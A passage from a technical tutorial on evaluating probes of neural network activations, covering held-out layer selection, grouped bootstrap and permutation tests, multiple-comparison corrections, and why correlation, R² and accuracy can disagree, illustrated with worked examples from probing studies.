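Suppose a network has 32 layers, none of which carries any information about a balanced binary target. An evaluator trains a probe on each and scores them all on the same 200 test items. Each probe is guessing, so its accuracy averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The best layer's score therefore averages 0.50 + 2.07 × 0.035, or about 0.57. The probability of reaching 0.60 by luck is about 0.3% for a single layer chosen in advance, but about 9% for the best of 32.

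Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors are correlated, and choosing the best layer on the test items usually inflates the score less than it would if the errors were independent. But evaluators also try several penalties, token positions and sets of labels, and each choice made on the test items adds to the inflation.

The simplest remedy is to set aside a third portion of the data. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) grouped its examples by search query, trained on 60% of the groups, chose the layer using another 20%, and scored that layer once on the remaining 20%.

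Nested cross-validation serves the same purpose when data are scarce. The evaluator divides the groups into, say, five folds, holds one out, and runs a second cross-validation within the other four, also split by group, to score every combination of layer and penalty. The evaluator then refits the probe on all four folds with the best combination, scores it once on the held-out fold, and repeats the process for each fold. The selected layer may differ between folds, so the average score measures the whole procedure, including the search, rather than any particular layer.

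*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used this method to predict, before a model had written any code, whether its code would pass the tests. Over 50 random splits, the mean AUROC was 0.881, with a 95% interval of ±0.008. Because the splits all reuse the same problems, that interval probably understates the uncertainty about performance on new problems.

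Standardizing the activations or reducing them to principal components is also part of training, so these steps should be fitted only on the training folds. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probed for information about a text's authorship, measured the effect of a small lapse. Its standardization step and a rotation were fitted without the outer test folds, but with the inner folds used to choose the penalty. Redoing the analysis without this leak changed d′ (the distance between the two classes' probe scores, in standard deviations) by −0.03 on average. The largest changes, −0.20 and +0.12, were big enough to matter for an individual result.

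### Hold out another dataset when the claim is general

Splitting the data by game or by question supports claims about new games or new questions of the same kind. If the claim is that a network represents something in general, the test data should come from a different source than the training data.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, show how much a probe's score can depend on which tasks it is tested on. They took hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning and copied each one into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They then trained probes to predict from the state whether the second run would give the right answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84 on new questions from the same task, 0.71 on other tasks of the same reasoning type, and 0.65 on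 tasks of a different type. Some of the information the probes use therefore carries over to other tasks, but much of it is specific to the training task.

Transfer can also fail almost completely. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, probed a model that had to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. A probe trained on three-line excerpts performed near chance on whole conversations. Evaluators also test transfer when they take a probe for whether a statement is true and apply it to a different dataset.

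If there is no second dataset, the evaluator can hold out a whole category from training. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* trained a probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth, which the probe still detected. This is better evidence for a general error signal than a high score on error types included in its training data.

### The interval around one score

Suppose a probe gets 120 of 200 independent test items right, so its accuracy is 0.60. The usual approximate 95% interval is

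$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{200}} = 0.60 \pm 0.068$$

or about 0.53 to 0.67. The probe is probably better than guessing, but the interval can't separate it from another probe that scores 0.64. Halving the width takes four times as many items.

The formula assumes that each item is an independent observation. A hundred Othello games of 60 moves, with 64 squares per position, give 384,000 labelled squares. If a probe gets 80% of them right, the formula gives an interval of ±0.0013, which is far too narrow. Squares from the same game share a history, so a probe that gets one square wrong is likely to get others in that position wrong, and the same squares wrong again a move later. Krishnamachari (2026) calls this mistake pseudoreplication in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* and warns that it can make intervals wrong by more than a factor of ten.

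A standard approximation shows how. If *N* items come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between the probe's being right on one item and on another from the same group, the items are worth only

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Here *m* is 3,840. A correlation of just 0.04 shrinks the 384,000 squares to about 2,500, and the interval widens to ±0.016, twelve times the naive figure. Adding squares from the same games would hardly help, whereas adding games would. The same applies to Mehrafarin and Konstas, who had 1.77 million hidden states per layer from Llama 3.1 8B but only 9,120 questions.

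In practice there's no need to estimate ρ, because the evaluator can resample whole games. This is a bootstrap by group:

1. Draw 100 games at random from the 100 test games, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every square of each drawn game and compute the accuracy.
3. Repeat 10,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

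One can compare two probes by computing the difference between their accuracies on each resample. The bootstrap is unreliable with only a few games, because they give a poor estimate of how much games vary. The bootstrap also holds the trained probe fixed, so it leaves out the variation from training on different data.

### The permutation test

An interval describes how precise a score is, while a permutation test estimates how high the same procedure would score if the labels were unrelated to the activations.

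This matters most when examples are few. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had 100 prompts and 8,192 activations for each, enough for a linear probe to fit even meaningless training labels perfectly. The test runs as follows:

1. Run the whole procedure on the real labels and record the held-out score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the items, leaving the activations alone.
3. Run the whole procedure again, including the choice of penalty and layer, and record the new score.
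4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *B* times.
5. Count the shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{B + 1}$$

*From Behavior to Mechanism* used 200 shuffles per layer. If four matched or beat the real score, *p* would be 5/201, or about 0.025. If none did, *p* would be 1/201, or about 0.005, the lowest value that 200 shuffles can give.

Step 3 must be done in full. If the evaluator reports the best of 32 layers as scored on the test items, each shuffled run must report its best layer too. In the earlier example, the shuffled scores would then centre on 0.57 instead of 0.50, and a real score of 0.60 would no longer look impressive. The evaluator must also refit the probe on each shuffle. On simulated data with no real effect and a 5% threshold, *Excess Separability* found that a bootstrap with a fixed probe gave false positives up to 8.7% of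 the time, while a permutation test that refitted the probe gave them 2.0 to 2.5% of the time. With ridge regression and a fixed penalty, refitting takes little compute because the predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels, so each shuffle needs only one multiplication.

The shuffle has to respect the groups as well. If every sentence in a document has the same label, the evaluator should shuffle labels between documents. For Othello, one option is to give each game the boards of another game, move by move, which keeps the correlations within a game and the number of discs at each move. (A control task is different again: it gives every occurrence of a word the same random label, so that a probe can memorize it.)

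### Protocols that combine these checks

*Represented but misread* uses one of the most complete sets of checks. It splits by source in both the outer and inner folds, chooses the penalty in the inner folds, and repeats the procedure with labels shuffled within each source. It also trains classifiers on the text alone, using short runs of characters or words, 14 surface statistics such as sentence length, and the average input embedding.

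Shuffled labels and text-only baselines detect different problems. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe that chose among ten emotions was right 63.6% of the time. With shuffled training labels it scored 10.6%, close to the 10% expected by chance, which gives no sign of a leak. But a classifier that used only weighted word counts scored 54.6%. The activations are clearly related to the labels, but most of the probe's accuracy can be achieved from the words alone.

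If a probe trained on shuffled labels scores well above chance, the evaluation may be flawed. Mendi and Bent probed for five types of situation, where chance is 0.20, and got 0.29 with shuffled labels. They select layers using only the training data, which should keep the average shuffled score near 0.20. With shuffled labels, picking the best of their 18 probed layers on about 60 test items would give roughly 0.29, so the reported score may be the best layer's. They sensibly use it as the baseline, and the probe trained on real labels scores well above it, at 0.51.

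Mehrafarin and Konstas used a more targeted shuffle. Early steps of reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. To test for this, they shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on the shuffled labels averaged an AUROC of 0.55, so position explains little of the real probes' 0.84.

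### Dead salmons and random networks

Running many tests without correcting for their number makes false positives more likely. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and a standard analysis that ran a great many uncorrected tests found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 32 layers, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0016, so the layer that reached 0.60 by luck, with a *p* of about 0.003, is no longer significant.

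*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on BERT with random weights. They ran 300 film-review sentences through it and looked for correlations between its activations and each sentence's sentiment. Many of the correlations had *p* below 0.05. A probe trained on the same activations also beat chance in cross-validation.

Correcting for multiple tests removes the stray correlations, as Méloux and colleagues point out. The probe is harder to deal with because random layers pass on information from the input, as in Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network. Here, that information includes words such as "awful" that predict sentiment. A permutation test may therefore correctly give a low *p* even though this BERT has learned nothing.

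To find out what training adds, they trained probes on 100 copies of BERT, each with new random weights, without shuffling the labels. They calculated *p* with the same formula, using the results from the random networks in place of those from shuffled labels. On sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

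They also probed for the coordinates of places in Pythia-160M, a small language model, after randomizing everything except the input embeddings. Probing the embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added something there. These results show that a probe doing better than a guess is weak evidence that training put the information there, though BERT's other layers may still contain information about sentiment or grammar.

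### How much data is enough?

The answer depends on the size of the difference that the evaluator wants to detect. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, a different team from the one that probed numbers in addition questions, studied comparisons between two probes on the same test items. They used McNemar's test, which looks only at the items on which the probes disagree. If *b* is the number that only the first probe gets right, and *c* the number that only the second gets right, the statistic is

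$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that on 200 items *b* is 30 and *c* is 18. The first probe is six points more accurate, but the statistic is only 3.0. With 400 items and the same proportions it would be 6.0.

Zhu and colleagues estimated the power of a comparison, meaning the chance of detecting a real difference, by drawing many subsets of the test items and counting how often the result was significant. They aimed for 80% power. A test set of 256 items was enough to distinguish BERT from a version damaged by training on scrambled sentences, because their accuracies differed by about 13 points. Distinguishing BERT from averaged word vectors on the tense of a sentence, where the gap was mostly 3 to 5 points, took more than 1,024 items, and 4,096 were enough. On a test for swapped words, even 16,384 items did not separate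 a linear probe from an MLP probe. They treat such a comparison as collapsed, meaning that the two probes are effectively the same and collecting more data would not help.

They also offer a formula that uses the gap seen in a small pilot study to recommend a training set size, but they miscount the possible probes. A probe with *D* + 1 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has $2^{32(D+1)}$ possible settings, but they used $2^{32} \times (D+1)$. For vectors of length 4,096 and a tolerance of 0.05 in accuracy, they get about 40,000 training examples, while the correct count gives about 73 million. Their simulations don't depend on the formula and are the better guide.

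A learning curve is a more practical way to choose the size of the training set. *From Encoding to Generation* trained its emotion probe on 80, 160, 240 and 320 examples per emotion, and test accuracy was 58.7%, 61.6%, 63.2% and 63.6%, respectively. The last 80 examples per emotion added only 0.4 points, so a larger training set would probably change accuracy very little.

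## Why correlation and accuracy can disagree

The same predictions can score high on one metric and low on another. For example, the predictions of Zhu, Dai and Sui's number probes correlated almost perfectly with the true numbers but came within 1% of them less than half the time. Both figures are correct, because correlation measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the true numbers, while accuracy measures how often they are close to them. The algebra below shows how much the two scores can differ.

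### Six scores for the same predictions

Here $y_i$ is the true value of test item *i*, $p_i$ is the probe's prediction for that item, and *n* is the number of items. The true values have mean $\bar{y}$ and standard deviation $s_y$, and the predictions have mean $\bar{p}$ and standard deviation $s_p$. Both standard deviations are calculated by dividing by *n*.

Mean squared error is the simplest score:

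$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Mean squared error (MSE) depends on the target's scale, so an MSE of 16 is excellent for city populations and terrible for digits. Its square root, the RMSE, is in the target's units and is easier to interpret. Because MSE squares each error, one very large error can outweigh thousands of good predictions.

R² compares the MSE with the variance of the target:

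$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{s_y^2}$$

A negative R² means the probe did worse than always guessing the test mean. If every test item has the same true value, the variance is zero and R² is undefined. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE*, argue for R² over MSE and similar error scores. R² has the advantage of not depending on units, but it depends on how spread out the test values are, which causes other problems.

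Pearson *r* is the covariance of predictions and true values, divided by both standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})(y_i - \bar{y})}{s_p\, s_y}$$

The Pearson correlation *r* between a probe's predictions and the true values runs from −1 to 1. Adding 50 to every prediction, or multiplying them all by 3, leaves *r* unchanged, so *r* does not measure whether the predictions have the right average or scale.

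Spearman rank correlation is Pearson *r* computed on ranks. The evaluator replaces the smallest true value with 1, the next with 2 and so on, does the same for the predictions, and correlates the two lists. Any transformation that keeps the predictions in the same order, such as taking logarithms, leaves the Spearman correlation unchanged. The measure therefore discards the distances between values as well as their average and scale.

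The last two scores count successes. Exact accuracy after rounding is the share of items for which $p_i$, rounded to the nearest whole number, equals $y_i$, so a miss by 1 and a miss by 900 count the same. Accuracy within a tolerance is the share of predictions that fall within a stated distance, or a stated percentage, of the true value. It counts near misses as successes, but it depends on a cut-off that the evaluator picks, and it doesn't measure how far the remaining predictions are outside that cut-off.

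"R²" can mean either the score defined above or the square of Pearson's *r*, and the two can differ greatly. *Quantitative Structure–Reactivity Relationships for Synthesis Planning*, a chemistry paper, points out that researchers have no universal convention for which meaning to use, and recommends that papers always state which one they report.

### R² is never higher than r²

The appendix of *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) splits the MSE into variances, a covariance and a difference in means. To derive the split, write each error as

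$$p_i - y_i = (p_i - \bar{p}) - (y_i - \bar{y}) + (\bar{p} - \bar{y})$$

then square it and average over the items. The deviations from each mean sum to zero, so the cross terms involving $\bar{p} - \bar{y}$ vanish. Since the covariance equals $r s_p s_y$, this leaves

$$\mathrm{MSE} = s_p^2 + s_y^2 - 2 r s_p s_y + (\bar{p} - \bar{y})^2$$

Completing the square gives

$$\mathrm{MSE} = (\bar{p} - \bar{y})^2 + (s_p - r s_y)^2 + (1 - r^2)\, s_y^2$$

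and dividing by $s_y^2$ and subtracting from one gives

$$R^2 = r^2 - \left(\frac{\bar{p} - \bar{y}}{s_y}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{s_p}{s_y} - r\right)^2$$

Both subtracted terms are squares, so R² cannot exceed *r*² on the same data. The first term penalizes predictions that are too high or too low on average, and the second penalizes predictions that are too spread out or too bunched together. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) traces this kind of split to a 1969 paper by Mincer and Zarnowitz, who called the three parts of the MSE the mean, slope and residual components.

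R² equals *r*² only when both penalties are zero. The least-squares line for predicting *y* from *p* has slope $r s_y / s_p$ and passes through the point where both variables take their means. If the penalties are zero, this line has slope 1 and intercept 0, so no linear recalibration (multiplying all the predictions by one number and adding another) would reduce the error. Otherwise, the best linear recalibration raises R² to *r*².

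Li (2017), in *Assessing the accuracy of predictive models for numerical data*, used simulations to show how far *r* and R² can differ. When every prediction was exactly 0.6 times the true value, *r* was 1 but R² was 0.33. At 0.3 times the true value, *r* was still 1 but R² was −1.06. With some noise added, raising the multiplier from 1 to 1.2 lowered R² from 0.93 to 0.75 but raised *r* from 0.970 to 0.979. Li concludes that *r* doesn't measure predictive accuracy at all. That is right, but some claims about a representation don't depend on accurate predictions.

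A probe's *r*² equals the R² it would have after the best linear recalibration, but finding that recalibration requires the test answers, so nobody could have applied it in advance. In *Cell-Type-Specific Expression Is Hard to Predict from Bulk*, Naveh, Miller and Keinan (2026) report both measures for a neural network that predicts gene activity in particular cell types. After they converted its predictions from a logarithmic scale back to ordinary units, the median R² was −0.012 and the median squared correlation was 0.232. In a separate test on new donors, they fitted the recalibration on validation data instead, and the median R² rose from 0.006 to 0.139. Recalibration can therefore help a good deal, but an evaluator should fit it on data outside the test set and report the resulting R² on the test set.

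### What a gap between r² and R² can reveal

On its own training data, a least-squares linear probe with an intercept and no penalty always has R² equal to *r*². Recalibrating the probe produces another linear probe, so it can't reduce the training error, which least squares has already minimized. On test data from the same source, R² and *r*² should stay close if there are many more examples than weights. A large gap therefore suggests overfitting, a heavy penalty, a shift between training and test data, or a probe that never finished training.

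The last of these may explain a puzzling result in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho, 2026). One target was the spectral centroid, roughly the average frequency of a sound, measured in hertz. On clips of filtered white noise, the linear probe had an *r* of 0.51 and an R² below −1. With the same target on a logarithmic scale of semitones, the linear probe reached an R² of 0.97. Martel et al. take the failure in hertz as evidence that the attribute lies on a curved surface in the embeddings, which a linear probe cannot follow.

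Curvature could explain a low R², but probably not one below −1. With 513 parameters, about 80,000 training clips, and test clips from the same generator, a properly fitted probe would do no worse than predicting the mean, which gives an R² of about zero. The training settings suggest that the probe was undertrained. With a learning rate of 0.001, the optimizer moves each parameter by roughly 0.001 per step, and 100 passes through the data amount to about 31,000 steps. Unless Martel and colleagues rescaled the targets first, the probe's offset could have reached only about 31, while the targets run into the thousands. Solving for the linear probe in closed form, as in ridge regression, would show whether undertraining caused the low R².

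### An R² of 0.999 and 4% accuracy

Take the integers from 0 to 999 as targets, each equally common, and give the probe independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The variance of the targets is (1000² − 1)/12, or about 83,333, and the MSE is 100. So

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{100}{83{,}333} \approx 0.9988, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{83{,}333}{83{,}333 + 100}} \approx 0.9994$$

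A rounded prediction is exact only if the error is smaller than 0.5, which is 0.05 standard deviations. Writing Φ for the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations, the probability is

$$2\,\Phi(0.05) - 1 \approx 0.040$$

About 4% of the predictions are exact. Recalibration can't help, because R² and *r*² already agree to five decimal places. The predictions have the right average and scale but are imprecise.

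The scores differ because they measure error on different scales. R² and *r* measure it relative to the standard deviation of the targets, which is 289, so an error of 10 is small, but it is large relative to the gap of 1 between neighbouring integers, which is the scale that matters for exact accuracy. For 95% of the rounded predictions to be exact, the standard deviation of the errors would have to fall to about 0.25, and R² would then be about 0.999999. On a graph of R² by layer, layers at 0.9988 and 0.999999 would look the same, even though the rounded predictions would be exact about 4% of the time at the first and about 95% at the second.

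Accuracy within a tolerance falls between correlation and exact accuracy. The same probe is within 10 of the true value 68% of the time but within 1% only 37% of the time, because 1% of a small number is a very strict limit. An accuracy figure of this kind therefore means little unless the evaluator states the tolerance.

The rank correlation is also about 0.999, but the probe puts neighbouring integers such as 241 and 242 in the right order only 53% of the time. The correlation is still high because most pairs of integers between 0 and 999 are hundreds apart, which makes them easy to order.

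### An r of 1 with every answer wrong

Now let the true values be 4, 5 and 6, and let the probe predict 0, 1 and 2. The predictions rise in perfect step with the targets, so both correlations are 1. Every prediction is 4 too low, so the MSE is 16. The variance of the targets is 2/3, which gives

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{16}{2/3} = -23$$

No rounded prediction is right, so exact accuracy is 0.

Here the whole error is in the mean component. The predictions have the right spread, and adding 4 to each would bring R² and accuracy to 1. In the previous example, by contrast, the probe was calibrated but imprecise. Either problem can produce a high *r* with low accuracy. R² helps to tell them apart because it falls well below *r*² only when the probe is miscalibrated.

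Accuracy can also look better than correlation. Suppose the targets are the integers from 0 to 99, once each, and the probe predicts all of them exactly except 99, for which it predicts 1,099. Exact accuracy is 99%. The single miss adds a million to the sum of squared errors, so the MSE is 10,000, R² is −11 and *r* is about 0.42. Spearman correlation is still 1, because the largest target still has the largest prediction. When accuracy is high but R² is very low, evaluators should plot the predictions before drawing any conclusion, since a few outliers may be responsible.

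### A wide range of targets raises the correlation

The first example has a simple general form. If a probe's errors are independent of the target, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then

$$r = \frac{s_y}{\sqrt{s_y^2 + \sigma^2}}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{s_y^2}$$

Both scores rise with $s_y$ even if σ stays the same. In the table, the errors always have a standard deviation of 10, and only the range of the integers changes.

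| Range of targets | Pearson *r* | R² | Exact after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 0.28 | −11.1 | 4% |
| 0 to 99 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 4% |
| 0 to 999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 4% |
| 0 to 9,999 | 0.99999 | 0.99999 | 4% |

The probe is no more accurate in the last row than in the first. (A probe trained on the digits 0 to 9 would learn to keep its predictions near 4.5, which would raise its R² slightly above zero, but *r* would still be low.) So a higher correlation on one dataset than on another may only mean that the first dataset has more varied targets.

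Medical researchers call the reverse effect range restriction. *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* reports a low correlation between a prototype's blood-oxygen readings and a reference device's, and attributes this to the volunteers' good health. Their oxygen saturation at rest ranged only from 94 to 100%, with a standard deviation of 1.35 points, whereas their heart rates varied over a range of 77 beats per minute. This explanation is sound but incomplete. Perfect readings would give *r* = 1 on any range, so the low value also means that the prototype's errors were large compared with a point or so of saturation. Bland and Altman, quoted in *A ratiometric-based measure of gene co-expression*, point out that a correlation depends on the population as well as on the variables.

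Pooling datasets widens the range too. Suppose half the test items have targets from 0 to 9 and the other half from 100 to 109, and the probe can only tell the halves apart, so it predicts 4.5 for every item in the first half and 104.5 for every item in the second. R² is then zero within each half but 0.997 over both together. *Representable but Unlearned* warns that a pooled R² need not equal any average of the R² values within each source, since pooling changes both the mean and the variance in the formula. When the test data come from several sources, or the numbers have different lengths, an evaluator should also report R² within each group.

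### Bracket sequences: positive r, negative R²

The choice between *r* and R² affects the conclusion of *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026). The study used small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, in which every bracket must close in the right order. The depth at each position is the number of brackets still open, so the depths in the string ([{}]) are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The main network had two layers and 64-dimensional activations, and was trained on strings with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10.

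They fitted a ridge probe to the final layer's activations to predict depth. A second probe predicted the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. They tested the probes on sequences like the training sequences, then ran two harder tests. In the first, they trained on sequences of up to 64 brackets and tested on sequences of at least 128. In the second, they trained on sequences no deeper than 4 and tested on sequences that reached a depth of 8 or more.

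| Target | Test sequences | Pearson *r* | R² | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Familiar | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Depth | Longer | 0.18 | −2.20 | 22.78 |
| Depth | Deeper | 0.38 | −1.00 | 16.14 |
| Distance | Familiar | 0.35 | −0.17 | 1.53 |
| Distance | Longer | 0.18 | −1.98 | 41.47 |
| Distance | Deeper | 0.19 | −1.18 | 18.76 |

Sharma and colleagues use *r* as their main score and give the others in an appendix. They chose *r* because the mean depth rises from about 1 on familiar sequences to about 5 on the deeper ones. They say this shift distorts MSE and R², while *r* is unaffected by scale.

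This is partly right, because R² compares the probe with a baseline that always predicts 5, the mean of the deeper set, and the probe could not have learned that mean from its training data. The MSE and R² together imply that depth has a variance of about 8 in the deeper set. A baseline that always predicts the old mean of 1 would have an MSE of about 8 + 4² = 24, so the probe's 16 is clearly better. If the question is only whether activations along some direction still increase with depth, a wrong offset doesn't matter, and *r* is a reasonable score.

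But the argument about scale is weak, because R² already divides the squared error by the variance of the test set. That variance is about eight times larger for the deeper sequences than for the familiar ones, which makes a good R² easier to reach at a given error size. R² still fell because the squared errors grew even faster, with the probe's RMSE rising from 0.8 to 4.0 levels of depth. The drop in *r* from 0.67 to 0.38 does not show that the predictions had become worse than a constant.

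Recalibration wouldn't make them accurate either. With an *r* of 0.38, the best possible linear correction gives an R² of 0.14. By the decomposition above, about 9.2 of the MSE of 16.1 comes from a wrong average or scale, and the other 6.9 would remain after the correction. On the familiar sequences, *r*² is 0.45 and R² is 0.44, so the predictions there were almost perfectly calibrated.

Sharma and colleagues also interpret the positive *r* as showing that the probes preserve the rank order of depth and distance on the harder tests. This interpretation is generous, because if predictions and depths were normally distributed, a probe with an *r* of 0.38 would order a random pair of positions correctly about 62% of the time, and one with an *r* of 0.18 about 56%. Spearman correlation would test the claim directly.

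The distance probe is the harder case for them. Its R² is −0.17 even on familiar sequences, where there is no shift in the mean to blame, yet they describe distance as strongly decodable early in training. An *r* of 0.35 supports a weak relation at best. They did check whether the probe's capacity was at fault for depth, by trying several penalties and by restricting the probe to the main directions of variation in the activations, and no setting gave a positive R² on either harder test. (Their main question was whether the network uses these quantities, and removing the depth direction from the activations had little effect on its predictions.)

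### The structural probe

Sometimes the target is a whole structure, and then even the meaning of "correct" is open to dispute. A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "the dog chased cats", the links are the–dog, dog–chased and chased–cats, so "the" and "cats" are three links apart. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether distances between a network's word vectors match these distances in the tree. Their probe learns a matrix *B* and predicts the number of links between words *i* and *j* as

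$$\hat{d}_{ij} = \| B(h_i - h_j) \|_2^2$$

Training minimizes the absolute difference between this prediction and the true number of links, over all pairs of words in a sentence. The evaluator draws a tree by taking the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total predicted distance.

Hewitt and Manning score the result in two ways. The undirected unlabeled attachment score, or UUAS, is the percentage of true links that appear in the predicted tree. The distance Spearman score is the rank correlation between a word's predicted and true distances to the words of the sentence, computed for each word and then averaged. On the language model BERT-large, layer 15 had the better UUAS (82.5 against 81.7) and layer 16 the better distance Spearman (0.87 against 0.86). The differences are small, but which layer is best for syntax depends on the score.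 A baseline that links each word to the next one has a UUAS of 48.9 and a distance Spearman of 0.58.

Both scores depend only on the order of the predicted distances, which determines the spanning tree. Hewitt and Manning point out that taking the square root of every predicted distance would therefore change the values but leave both scores the same. They hypothesize that squared distance equals the number of links, and they train the probe to make the two equal. Testing this stronger hypothesis would also require the mean error in links, or R².

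### A parser with the same parameters

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept Hewitt and Manning's distance function, with the same matrix *B* to learn, and changed only the loss. They borrowed the new loss from an established type of parser, a program that predicts the tree of a sentence. For a true tree *t* it is

$$\ell = \sum_{(i,j) \in t} \hat{d}_{ij} \;-\; \min_{t'} \sum_{(i,j) \in t'} \hat{d}_{ij}$$

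The first sum is the total predicted length of the true tree, and the second is the length of the shortest tree that connects the same words. The loss is zero when the true tree is the shortest. Distances between words that aren't linked in the true tree affect the loss only if they are short enough to put a wrong link into the shortest tree.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained both versions on the last layer of a multilingual BERT, in Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish, with at most 12,000 sentences per language. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of the nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher distance Spearman in all nine, and the parser's correlations were especially low in Japanese and Arabic. Both used the same network, sentences and form of distance function, so the reversal comes from how well each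 loss matches each score.

For example, in a chain of five linked words, A–B–C–D–E, the true distances from A to the other words are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A parser can reach zero loss by placing linked words 3 units apart and all other pairs 4 units apart, which amounts to labelling each pair "near" or "far". The shortest tree is then the true chain, so UUAS is 100%. But the predicted distances from A are 3, 4, 4 and 4, and their rank correlation with the true distances is only 0.77 because they don't distinguish words two links apart from words four links apart.

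The remedy is to count links along the predicted tree and use those counts as the distances. In the chain, this gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the correlation becomes 1. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues did this for both versions, the average gap in correlation across the nine languages shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour. The parser's lead in UUAS did not carry over to the correlation. They explain that neither version recovers every tree, and that the parser's mistakes strongly affect the recomputed distances. One wrong link can change the distances between many pairs of words.

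They tentatively recommend UUAS, partly because researchers already understand it well, and partly because good distances seem easier to recover from a good tree than a good tree from good distances. More generally, they ask anyone who proposes a new score to justify it, and to study the score separately from the network.

One of their reviewers objected that the parser's loss builds the tree into the training, so we can no longer ask whether the probe found trees by itself. They replied that the structural probe is also trained on the true trees, converted into tables of distances. That reply seems right, and it applies to supervised probes generally.

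A better defence of distance Spearman is that Hewitt and Manning set out to test whether distance in the vector space reflects distance in the tree for *every* pair of words. They acknowledge that a more powerful parser would recover better trees. A space that encoded only "near" and "far" would refute their hypothesis but could still give a perfect UUAS. Recomputing the distances from the predicted tree removes the evidence that distinguishes such a space from one that reflects tree distance. So if the claim is that a simple readout can recover the tree, UUAS is the right score and the parser is the better probe, but a claim about the geometry of the whole space requires scoring the raw distances.

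UUAS also has limits, since it averages over very different kinds of link. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, computed it separately for each grammatical relation and found wide variation: probes recovered the links within fixed multi-word expressions very well, but those between a main clause and an adverbial clause ("the cookies burned because I forgot them") poorly. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, fairly criticize UUAS for recording only whether a link exists and not how strongly the probe predicts it. They also want it to penalize false links, but it already does so for a spanning tree, because the predicted and true trees have the same number of links and each false link therefore replaces a true one.

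### Order, value or exact identity

The claim should determine the score, and the evaluator should settle on both before looking at the test results.

| Claim about the representation | Suitable score | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| It puts items in the right order | Spearman correlation | Share of close pairs in the right order |
| It varies linearly with the target, up to offset and scale | Pearson *r* | Range of the test values |
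| A fixed probe recovers the value | R² | RMSE in the target's units |
| A fixed probe recovers the value to a stated precision | Accuracy within that tolerance | Typical size of the misses |
| It identifies the exact value | Exact accuracy | Majority baseline |

A claim about order is often enough. For example, arguing that a network distinguishes shallow brackets from deep ones doesn't require recovering their exact depth. But a correlation alone can't show that a network represents a number well enough to add it correctly. That claim also needs an exact-match score, because a sum that is off by one is wrong. The claim that one fixed probe works on new kinds of data depends on the predicted values themselves, so it needs an R² computed on the new data without recalibration, even if *r* is high.

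All of these scores come from the same list of predictions, so computing all of them takes almost no extra work, and a disagreement between them helps diagnose the probe. Exact accuracy needs the most careful baseline, since a probe for the squares of a mostly empty board can score highly by predicting "empty" every time.

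## How empty and rare cells change the reported score

Many probes predict a whole grid instead of a single label. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on transcripts of chess games and fitted 64 linear probes at each layer, one per square. Each probe chooses among 13 classes, which are "empty" and the six kinds of piece on each side. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, describe this 13-class design as the most common one. Evaluators usually report the share of squares classified correctly. When most squares are empty, this share can be high even if the probes miss many pieces.

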